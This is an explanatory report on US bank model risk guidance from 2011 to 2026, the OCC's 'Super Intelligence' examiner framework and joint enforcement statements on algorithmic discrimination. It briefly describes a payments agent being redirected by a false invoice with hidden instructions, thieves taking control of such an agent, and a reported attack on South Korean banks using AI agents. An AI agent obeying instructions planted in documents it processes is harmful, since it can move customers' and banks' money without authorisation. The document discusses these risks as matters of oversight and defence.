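The 2011 guidance called for one party to keep an inventory of all the bank's models. Each entry was to describe the model's purpose, its actual use and any limits on that use, the source of its inputs, the people responsible for it, and the dates of its last update and of past and planned validations. A bank can use the list to see, for example, that five of its models depend on the same forecast of house prices and could all go wrong together.

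The guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed people who are objective about the model and can get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Validators have little incentive to find faults if their bonuses depend on a product launch, and no influence if nobody has to respond to their reports. The regulators therefore wanted validation staff to have explicit authority to challenge developers, and control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use. They warned banks not to rely on complaints from a model's users, who rarely object to errors that benefit them. For example, loan officers paid by volume are unlikely to report that a scoring model is approving too many applicants.

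### One credit score, from design to back-test

Suppose the national bank with $50 billion in assets builds its own score for credit card applicants. It trains a machine learning algorithm on 200,000 past accounts to estimate the chance that an applicant will default within two years. The score is a model under the 2011 definition, so it goes into the inventory, and staff who did not build it must validate it before the bank uses it. The guidance divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

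Conceptual soundness is the quality of the model's design. Validators ask why the developers chose each variable and whether the people in the data resemble future applicants. The 200,000 accounts all belong to customers the bank accepted, so the algorithm has learned nothing directly about applicants like those it used to refuse. Validators also test sensitivity by changing the inputs slightly. If a 1% cut in an applicant's income raises the estimated risk from 4% to 9%, the model is probably unstable.

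Machine learning makes validation harder. In a traditional scorecard, a validator can read the weight of each variable, but a machine learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can easily trace. On March 31, 2021, five agencies (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB and NCUA) asked the public about such problems in a *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished between explaining how a model works overall and explaining how it reached one applicant's result. They noted that researchers had developed "post-hoc" methods for both, which interpret a model's outputs rather than its design. A validator who relies on these methods knows which inputs seem to matter, but may not know how the model will behave in new conditions.

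The agencies also asked about overfitting, in which an algorithm learns patterns in its training data that do not hold for the wider population. Developers usually check for it by testing the finished model on accounts left out of training. Under the 2011 guidance, such tests were an important part of development but did not replace checking the model against later events.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins to use the score. Staff check that the incoming data are accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the score with a benchmark, such as a commercial credit score. They also track overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores the model. If overrides are frequent, or consistently lead to better results than the score, the model probably needs revision.

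Some machine learning models update themselves as new data arrive. The five agencies observed that such a model can drift from the version validators reviewed, and that the performance thresholds set at the start may no longer be meaningful. Annual reviews may be too infrequent for a model that changes every night.

Outcomes analysis compares estimates with what happened, and back-testing is its best-known form. Two years after launch, the bank can check how the first 10,000 accounts it opened with the score turned out. These figures are invented.

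| Estimated risk of default | Accounts | Defaults forecast | Range expected from chance alone | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 28 to 52 | 44 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 72 to 108 | 97 |
| 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 99 to 141 | 158 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 100 to 140 | 171 |

For a group of *n* accounts with estimated risk *p*, the range is *np* ± 1.96√(*np*(1 − *p*)). If the estimates are right, the actual number of defaults should fall within this range about 95% of the time. For the 6% group, the square root is 10.6, so the range is 120 defaults plus or minus about 21.

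The score ranks people correctly, since each group defaulted more often than the one above it in the table, but its default forecasts for the two riskiest groups are too low. The guidance called for several tests because some are better at checking rank order and others at checking absolute accuracy. A bank that uses the score only to choose among applicants could accept this result, but one that also uses it to set interest rates would charge risky customers too little.

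The formula assumes that customers default independently. In a recession many people default together, so the true range is wider than the table shows, and the validators have to judge whether the model or the economy was at fault. If they blame the model, the bank adjusts it, has independent staff review the change, and tests the old and new versions side by side. Because two years is a long time to wait for results, the regulators also wanted early warning measures, such as the share of customers who miss their first payments.

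A bank that licenses its score from a vendor may never see the code. The guidance called for such a bank to obtain the vendor's development evidence and test results, rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks, check the score against its own customers' outcomes, and have a plan in case the vendor was no longer available.

None of these tests establishes that a score treats protected groups lawfully. In a 2021 request with 17 questions, the five agencies asked whether model risk practices helped or hindered fair lending checks. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported worries that the request would lead to rules that stifled new techniques. The agencies did not go on to issue a joint rule on AI.

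### Guidance or a rule in disguise

The word "should" appears throughout the 2011 guidance. The regulators wrote that all banks "should ensure that internal policies and procedures are consistent with" its principles and with supervisory expectations, which is easy to read as an order.

Annual reviews show how advice can come to be treated as a requirement. The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still good. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

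In April 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve had never submitted to Congress, was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Federal Reserve replied that its letters do not bind institutions and only communicate its supervisory views to the industry and its own staff. It did not say whether SR 11-7 met the act's definition of a rule.

On October 22, 2019, GAO decided that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019), it reasoned that the letter was an agency statement, applied to the future and set out policy. The letter did not have to be binding to qualify, because the act's legislative history expressly mentions guidelines and statements of policy.

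GAO then considered the act's exceptions, the most relevant of which covers agency procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO held that SR 11-7 did not qualify, because it could lead banks to change their internal operations in core areas such as lending and setting capital. It drew on its earlier decisions about guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies and about a management plan for Alaska's Tongass National Forest.

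The decision supported the banks' complaint in one respect, because an outside body had found that a supposedly voluntary document had "a substantial impact on the regulated community". The decision did not make the guidance binding or invalid, and Congress did not use its chance to cancel the guidance.

The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had petitioned for a binding regulation on the status of guidance because they did not want banks to have to rely on a September 2018 interagency statement that guidance lacks the force of law. In January 2021 the FDIC, OCC, CFPB and NCUA each issued a final rule that granted much of the petition, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). The Federal Reserve published its own rule, *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), in April.

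Under these binding parallel rules, the agencies do not take enforcement actions or issue supervisory criticisms for non-compliance with guidance. The OCC said this had long been its policy. Banks still had no binding rule about models in general.

Under the 2021 rules, an examiner cannot write that a bank has violated SR 11-7, but can still write that the bank fails to test its credit score and explain why this is unsafe, instead of citing the guidance. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this changed examiners' habits, because examinations are confidential.

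### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a text about half as long. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The three regulators also withdrew the 2021 statement on money-laundering models, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new text keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but loosens much of the rest.

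| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in view | All that the issuing agencies supervise, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | "Complex" quantitative methods; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
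| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Immaterial models | Simpler risk management where models matter less to the bank | Bank may simply identify and monitor them |
| Use before full validation | When, for example, data are lacking, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigor of the review counts for more than the organization chart |
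| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Effect of departing from the guidance | No statement | No supervisory criticism |

The $30 billion threshold is flexible. The three regulators expect the guidance to be "most relevant" above it, and possibly relevant below it for a bank that has many complex models or unusual activities. The OCC's bulletin calls the guidance applicable to all community banks, subject to its limitations, while the FDIC's letter, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), describes it as generally not applying to models at banks of $30 billion or less that lack significant exposure to model risk. Since the guidance isn't binding, the threshold mainly guides where examiners spend their time.

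The narrower definition removes some things that worried the regulators in 2011, when they warned that spreadsheets used to produce estimates were "particularly prone to model risk". The new text excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that rejects every applicant with a recent bankruptcy is therefore probably outside the guidance, although it may turn away more people than a subtle flaw in a machine learning score would.

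The 2011 guidance counted poor decisions as a harm alongside financial loss. The 2026 guidance still mentions flawed decisions as a possible result of model use, but it defines model risk by its financial consequences. This change matters just as much for borrowers, because a score that leads a bank to wrongly refuse creditworthy people harms them but may cost the bank very little.

In the 2011 guidance, materiality already affected how elaborate a bank's controls had to be. The 2026 text bases materiality on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is the model's significance to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, with more weight on uses such as meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk. The hypothetical credit card score would probably be material and need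 rigorous testing, while a model that predicts how many customers will phone on Mondays might need only an entry on a list and an occasional check.

The sentence that drew the most attention says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". It changed little in law because the 2021 rules already contained that commitment. A footnote adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's letter is more cautious, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

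### A narrower meaning of unsafe

The footnote makes the general power over unsafe practices the regulators' fallback, but within months two of them narrowed that power. The OCC and FDIC issued a rule, published on September 1, 2026 and effective on November 2, that defines an unsafe or unsound practice for the institutions they supervise. No regulation had defined the term before, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026). Under the rule, the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must either have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

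Some commenters reminded the agencies that Horne had spoken of *possible* consequences. Others objected that a danger can be excessive without being likely, and that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late. The agencies kept "likely" because they thought it balanced probability, clarity and simplicity.

The invented back-test, in which 470 customers defaulted instead of the forecast 370, illustrates the difference. If each extra default costs $5,000, the error costs $500,000, or 0.001% of the bank's $50 billion in assets. An error a hundred times larger would still be only 0.1%. If the bank had never run the test, an examiner might previously have found that imprudent, but would now struggle to show that it was likely to do the bank material harm.

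The same rule raises the standard for a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding examiners use to make a bank fix a problem before it warrants an enforcement order. According to Cooley, the new standard puts material financial risks ahead of weaknesses in policies and process. Model risk management consists largely of policies, process and documentation. Examiners can still make observations about weak procedures, but under the agencies' proposal they could not treat these as formal findings. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

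### The footnote on generative AI

The word "should" is common in the 2011 guidance but appears only once in the main text of its replacement, in a footnote about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions through other software. The regulators described these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excluded them from the guidance. They wrote that a bank's own risk management practices "should guide" its choice of controls for them. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

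The 2011 definition of a model did not clearly cover systems such as chatbots either, because a chatbot's reply is not a quantitative estimate. But a footnote in the 2011 guidance called for "a rigorous control process" for qualitative approaches outside the definition, while the 2026 footnote lets each bank set its own standard.

The 2026 guidance excludes large language models, but this exclusion is hard to apply when a bank connects them to models the guidance covers. For example, a national bank might use a large language model to read applicants' bank statements and pass an income figure to its credit-scoring model. The guidance covers only the scoring model, yet an error in reading a statement can make the score wrong. Because the guidance treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, a careful bank would test the income figures anyway.

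Five years after the first request for information on banks' use of AI, the three regulators announced that they would soon issue another on model risk, which would consider generative and agentic AI in particular. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for these systems.

The CFPB and NCUA joined the 2021 request but, like FHFA, did not sign the 2026 guidance. The CFPB's absence matters most to borrowers. Of the three lenders that license the same credit score, the guidance covers only the national bank.

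### Arguments over the change

The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and to base examinations on risk. The compliance website RiskTemplate (2026) quoted Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying that the old guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made innovation harder. According to RiskTemplate, banks could not get clear answers on whether adding a large language model to a product created a "model".

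The complaint about small banks is persuasive, because yearly paperwork on a simple model does little for anyone. The complaint about uncertainty is a weaker argument for the new text, because banks now know that generative systems fall outside the guidance but not what examiners will consider adequate control of them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) makes this criticism, especially about agentic AI, which it says regulators have left bankers to sort out. It cites a count by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in coverage.

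Others think the omission matters less. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks even though regulators are reluctant to write definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use on these systems. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, published his article on September 25, 2026, five weeks before the OCC and FDIC's narrower definition of an unsafe practice took effect.

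That definition weakens the argument, since it limits what examiners can do when a bank ignores them. The OCC and FDIC defend it by citing the bank failures of March 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank's, as evidence that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. Opponents cite the 2008 crisis, when regulations could not keep up with changes in banks' products. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

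## How bank examiners handle generative AI without joint guidance

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC left generative and agentic AI out of their new model risk guidance in April 2026 but promised to issue a request for information about these systems. Such a request collects public comments to help agencies decide whether to act, and it imposes no duties on banks. In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Goodwin told clients in May that the request was due in the "near future" and that formal guidance would probably follow.

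The agencies do not appear to have issued the request for information by early December. They have said it will cover banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, but have not released its questions. Even a prompt request might not have produced guidance, since the 2021 request led to no joint rule.

The Federal Reserve has pointed banks to their general controls. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said on May 1 that she expected other risk management and governance practices to support generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

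Banks also had voluntary material from the Treasury Department. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes a shared glossary and a risk management framework, both written by a partnership between a government committee and an industry council. These are the first two of six planned resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026).

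### Questions in the examination room

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for guidance. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Supervisors also asked how banks protected client data, which subcontractors their vendors relied on, what would happen if a system failed, and whether banks had "kill switches" to shut a system down at once.

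One unnamed source told Reuters that AI comes up in every bank examination, but outsiders cannot check the claim. Reuters' sources agreed that the regulators were still trying to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet prescribing controls.

By October the questions had widened. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about advanced models, including whether the banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

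The October questions are mostly about security and dependence on suppliers, which the tests in the model risk guidance were not designed to assess. A validator can find that a model's estimates are accurate without learning who could tamper with the model or cut off access to it. Anand and colleagues mention a recent attack on South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code.

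### The state examiners' playbook

State regulators were the first to publish their examiners' questions. On September 16, 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI Supervisory Framework. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as a resource for state examiners who assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms. The framework includes questions, document lists and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

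State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, according to Pape, but the four largest banks have national charters.

The playbook is probably most useful at nonbank lenders, which no federal agency examines for soundness. Of the three lenders that license the same chatbot, only the nonbank mortgage lender falls outside both the April guidance and the OCC's later framework. State examiners can now ask that lender a common set of questions.

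According to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026), state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision by mid-November, which led to expectations for how firms document their use of AI.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which sets out a framework for its own examiners. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported that the OCC considered the bulletin the first guidance of its kind. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not join the OCC in issuing it.

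The title comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed in September and the Federal Register published on October 2. The order made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the government's term for what federal law calls artificial intelligence. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability, but in a federal bulletin the term now also covers ordinary tools such as fraud filters.

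The OCC says the term includes the technologies that the statute defines as artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Examiners cannot inspect a technology's promise, so in practice the statutory definition determines the scope. The order did not amend that statute, and the new name gives the OCC no additional power over banks.

The order had a smaller effect on the framework. The OCC cited it when stating support for reasonable adoption of SI and disclosing that it had used SI to help prepare the framework, which a human then reviewed, edited and approved.

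The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance still applies to other models. Its central idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to those consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

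This example differs from the April guidance, which allowed a bank to leave such a simple agent off its list of models. Under the November framework, an examiner may spend more time on the agent than on a large language model.

The OCC grouped sixteen components under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might look at |
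|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | What the system may and may not do, who can start it, which data it can reach |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How serious a failure would be, and whether staff could reverse it |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Whether an agent has wider permissions than its job needs |
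| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the system, and what senior management hears about it |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Whether staff can suspend the system and carry on without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that the controls still work |

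Several components of the OCC's framework adapt familiar banking practices to systems whose behavior is harder to predict. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that data governance may cover the new data a system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data a bank puts in. Under the compliance component, super intelligence (SI) doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but it may make it harder for the bank to explain an outcome or notice a violation.

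Model risk management changes the most. A bank can back-test a credit score because it eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. A chatbot's answers have no such outcome to be checked against, and the same question may produce a different answer each time. The OCC therefore suggests that banks may adjust the frequency, scope and independence of validation to account for this variability and for vendors that continuously update their models.

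Because a chatbot's answers can vary, a tester may have to ask the same question many times to find a rare harmful answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular question 1% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. A tester who asks the question 50 times has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing the harmful answer, and must ask about 300 times to reduce that chance to 5%. If the vendor then updates the model, the earlier results may no longer apply.

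### A drafting assistant and a payments agent

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of SI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how much authority the bank has given the system to act) and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster lists further considerations, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and where the system came from.

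Suppose the national bank with $50 billion in assets introduces two tools, an assistant that suggests wording for internal reports and an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and starts payments.

| | Drafting assistant | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of failure | A wrong or awkward sentence in a report | Money in the wrong account, perhaps beyond recovery |
| Transfer of agency | Almost none, because an employee decides whether to use the text | Substantial, because the agent acts within its permissions |
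| Human oversight | An employee reads each draft | Depends on which payments staff approve |
| Likely tier | Low | High |

The ranking depends on how the bank uses the tools, so it would hold even if the assistant ran on the most capable model available and the agent on a short list of fixed rules. The assistant would belong in a higher tier if the bank let it write and send letters to customers about frozen accounts without review, and the agent would belong in a lower tier if it could only prepare payments for an employee to release.

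The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Operating volume is one of the factors that may determine which is suitable.

If the agent handles 1,200 payments a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 40 hours of work a day, or five people. The bank might instead require approval only for payments of $10,000 or more. If these make up 5% of the total, one employee can check all 60 in two hours, while the bank monitors the other 1,140 without approving each one.

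Monitoring helps only if someone can act in time, and an instant payment may be final before an employee has read the alert. The bank could delay small payments for an hour or set a daily limit on the agent's total payments. Without such measures, nominal human oversight does little to reduce the risk.

Approval can also become a formality, because an employee who releases hundreds of correct payments a day may stop reading them closely. An examiner would learn more from the employee's record of rejected payments, or from a test with a few fake invoices, than from a policy that requires a signature.

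Average accuracy is also a weak measure for this agent because it doesn't account for the size of each mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the agent would make about 1.2 mistakes a day, or 300 in a year of 250 working days. Most would probably be small duplicate payments that suppliers return, but one false invoice with hidden instructions for the agent could cost more than all of them. The OCC's monitoring component therefore covers rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

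### A framework without expectations

The OCC explicitly said that its framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and nothing in it is an enforceable standard. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their SI or how they manage its risks. The framework usually uses "may" and "could" to describe what banks do, while the 2011 model risk guidance relied on "should".

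A bank therefore cannot violate the framework. As with the model risk guidance, an examiner who finds that the payments agent has no shutdown control has to explain why that is unsafe or which law the bank breaks as a result.

The bank cannot rely on the framework for protection either, because it could address all sixteen components and still face criticism if the agent sent payments to a sanctioned company. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and expects to update it regularly, so a bank that builds its controls around the current text may have to revise them.

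Banks will probably treat the document as more than background reading. Schroeder notes that they typically comply closely with documents of this kind. A compliance officer who knows the examiner's sixteen topics has reason to prepare something on each.

Examiners should not treat SI as a separate category of risk, and the OCC doesn't require a bank to define a separate SI risk appetite, meaning the amount of such risk it is willing to accept. Yet the governance component, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, mentions that the board and senior management may establish one. This could confuse that officer, but the two statements are consistent because a separate risk appetite is optional. Cautious banks will still be tempted to adopt one because the option appears in the examiners' document.

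GAO found that the 2011 model risk guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and the OCC's disclaimers do not settle whether the new framework is one too. The OCC has a better case for the exception for agency procedures because it wrote the framework for its own staff. That case weakens if banks reorganize their controls around the framework.

### Reaching the companies that supply the models

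Few banks build their own large language models. The payments agent might come from a software company that rents a model from an AI developer and runs it on a third company's servers. Bank regulators have two ways to reach these suppliers.

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when an outside firm performs certain services for a bank, the bank's federal regulator can examine that work directly, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator of the arrangement within 30 days. The act covers check processing, statement preparation and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions".

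An agent that processes invoices fits that description fairly well, so the OCC could probably examine the software company's work. It is less clear whether the OCC could examine the AI developer, which may have no contract with the bank and sells the same model to hospitals, schools and retailers. Even if the act covers the part of the developer's service that the bank uses, examining that part would reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Other agencies handle federal testing of the most capable models.

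Examiners can oversee AI suppliers indirectly, through the banks that hire them. In June 2023 the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. It covers planning, checking a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring performance and ending the relationship. A bank that hires a supplier remains responsible for operating safely and obeying the law. Because the guidance applies to suppliers of every kind, it does not exclude generative AI, unlike the April 2026 text.

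For the payments agent, the bank might negotiate a right to see test results, notice before the supplier changes the underlying model, and prompt reports of security incidents. It would also need a plan for processing invoices if the supplier shut down. A large bank may get these terms, but a small one usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract. The 2023 document places no duties on suppliers.

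The NCUA can oversee credit unions' vendors only indirectly. It had temporary power to examine them from 1998, when regulators feared that computers would fail at the turn of the century, until the end of 2001. It can now ask a vendor to cooperate, but the vendor may refuse. GAO asked Congress in 2015 to consider giving the NCUA the power to examine vendors and repeated the point in its 2025 report on AI in financial services.

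In that report, GAO found that financial regulators mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. The NCUA stood out because it lacked authority over technology suppliers and its model risk guidance was too limited in scope and detail. GAO recommended that the agency broaden the guidance, but only Congress can grant it authority over suppliers. If the national bank and the federal credit union buy the same chatbot, the OCC may be able to examine the supplier's work for the bank, while the NCUA has to rely on what the credit union can find out.

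### The limits on supervisory criticism

Examiners' options for acting on banks' answers to their questions also changed in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported that Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould wrote to bank chief executives on February 27 to announce a review of examiners' outstanding formal findings, called matters requiring attention, that had not yet led to enforcement. The review would focus on material harm, reasonably expected material risks to a bank's finances, and material risks to the deposit insurance fund.

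The OCC and FDIC then put a similar standard into the rule that took effect on November 2, two days before the OCC issued its SI framework. The framework directs examiners to consider the potential consequences of a failure, while the rule generally depends on whether material financial harm is *likely*.

The payments agent shows how much these standards can differ. If thieves took control of it for a day and sent 1,140 payments of just under $10,000 each, the bank would lose at most $11.4 million, about 0.02% of its assets. An examiner could place the agent in a high tier under the framework and still be unable to show that the lack of a shutdown control was likely to cause the bank material harm. The examiner could mention the problem as an observation, which the bank would be freer to ignore than a formal finding.

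The OCC recently removed reputation risk from its examinations, according to an OCC list reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency*. A chatbot that insults customers or invents bank policies may do more damage to a bank's reputation than to its finances. Examiners now have fewer grounds for objecting to such answers unless they also break a law, such as the ban on deceptive practices.

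### The dispute over fixed rules

Regulators defend their restraint mainly by arguing that generative and agentic AI are changing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, as Stanley summarized their position in June. Bowman has added that low-risk uses deserve a lighter regulatory touch (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). She has also worked on a draft report on sound AI practices from the Financial Stability Board, a body of national financial authorities. In a July speech reprinted in *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026), she said she hoped to finalize the report later in the year.

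The argument about speed is strong against rules that specify a technique or an accuracy threshold, but weaker against rules about process. The home valuation rule requires lenders to adopt quality controls and lets them choose the method, so it need not change when the models do. Several of the OCC's components could work the same way, since a list of systems, an accountable executive and a means of shutting an agent down would be useful with almost any technology. But the valuation rule took fourteen years, and fixing a badly drafted rule on AI agents would require another round of notice and comment.

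The April guidance gave bankers freedom, but it is hard to also give them the certainty they want. American Banker's opinion article argued that examiners would still ask each bank how it monitors and challenges its generative AI, and that banks would need an answer. It cited Enron, which had a risk committee, as a warning against controls that exist only on paper. The OCC's framework removes some of the uncertainty by showing national banks what examiners may ask, but it doesn't tell them which answers are good enough.

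State attorneys general want Congress to act. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted their appeal with the federal agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance. Another practical reason to turn to Congress is that federal law generally keeps states from examining national banks, although a state attorney general can sue one for breaking state laws that still apply to it. A binding federal standard could cover every bank, whatever its charter.

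The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap the limits on supervisory criticism, which they could do without new legislation. The OCC and FDIC's focus on financial weaknesses suits a case like Silicon Valley Bank, whose bond losses were visible in its accounts before it collapsed. A hijacked AI agent or a compromised supplier may give no such warning, and the main place to look for the weakness beforehand is in a bank's procedures, which examiners now find harder to criticize.

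## The joint enforcement statements of 2023 and 2024

The OCC wrote its framework for examiners, who can inspect a bank before anything goes wrong. Agencies that enforce discrimination law across the economy mostly have no examiners and act after someone complains. On April 25, 2023, four agencies issued a joint statement telling companies that existing law already covered their algorithms. The signatories were Rohit Chopra, director of the CFPB; Kristen Clarke, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; Charlotte Burrows, chair of the EEOC; and Lina Khan, chair of the FTC.

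Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, defined "automated systems" as any software or algorithmic process that automates workflows and helps people complete tasks or make decisions. This definition covers both simple scoring formulas and chatbots. Their main point was that existing legal authorities apply to such systems "just as they apply to other practices".

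The agencies attributed discrimination by automated systems to data, opacity, and design and use. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble its best-paid employees. If most of those employees are men, the software may learn to favor details more common in men's applications, which is a data problem. If the vendor will not explain the ranking, the company cannot tell whether it is fair. If the vendor designed the software for hiring engineers but the company uses it to hire warehouse staff, the ranking may reward qualities the job does not need.

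Opacity keeps people from finding unequal results, though it doesn't cause them. Problems of design and use often arise between two firms, because the vendor knows the software but doesn't know the job as well as the employer does.

The four agencies supported their claim with earlier work. The CFPB cited a circular on explaining credit refusals, and the Civil Rights Division cited a court filing on algorithms that screen tenants. The EEOC cited its guidance on disability and hiring software, and the FTC cited cases in which it had required firms to destroy algorithms trained on improperly collected data. The law firm WilmerHale told clients that the statement broke no new ground.

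### Nine agencies in 2024

Five more agencies joined a year later. EEOC's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), dated April 3, has ten signatories, two of them from the Justice Department. The definition, the three sources of harm and the closing pledge are nearly identical to those in the 2023 statement. The main addition is a longer account of each agency's work.

| Agency | Joined | Examples of its work in the 2024 statement |
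|---|---|---|
| CFPB | 2023 | Circulars on explaining credit refusals; the proposed home valuation rule |
| Justice Department | 2023 | Court filing on tenant screening; efforts against scams that use generative AI |
| EEOC | 2023 | Guidance on hiring software under disability law and Title VII |
| FTC | 2023 | A ban on one company's use of facial recognition for surveillance |
| Department of Education | 2024 | Investigation of complaints about educational technology |
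| Department of Health and Human Services | 2024 | Rules on health algorithms and electronic health records |
| Department of Homeland Security | 2024 | A policy on its own use of AI |
| HUD | 2024 | Guidance cautioning landlords about tenant-screening companies |
| Department of Labor | 2024 | Requests for federal contractors' records on AI in hiring |

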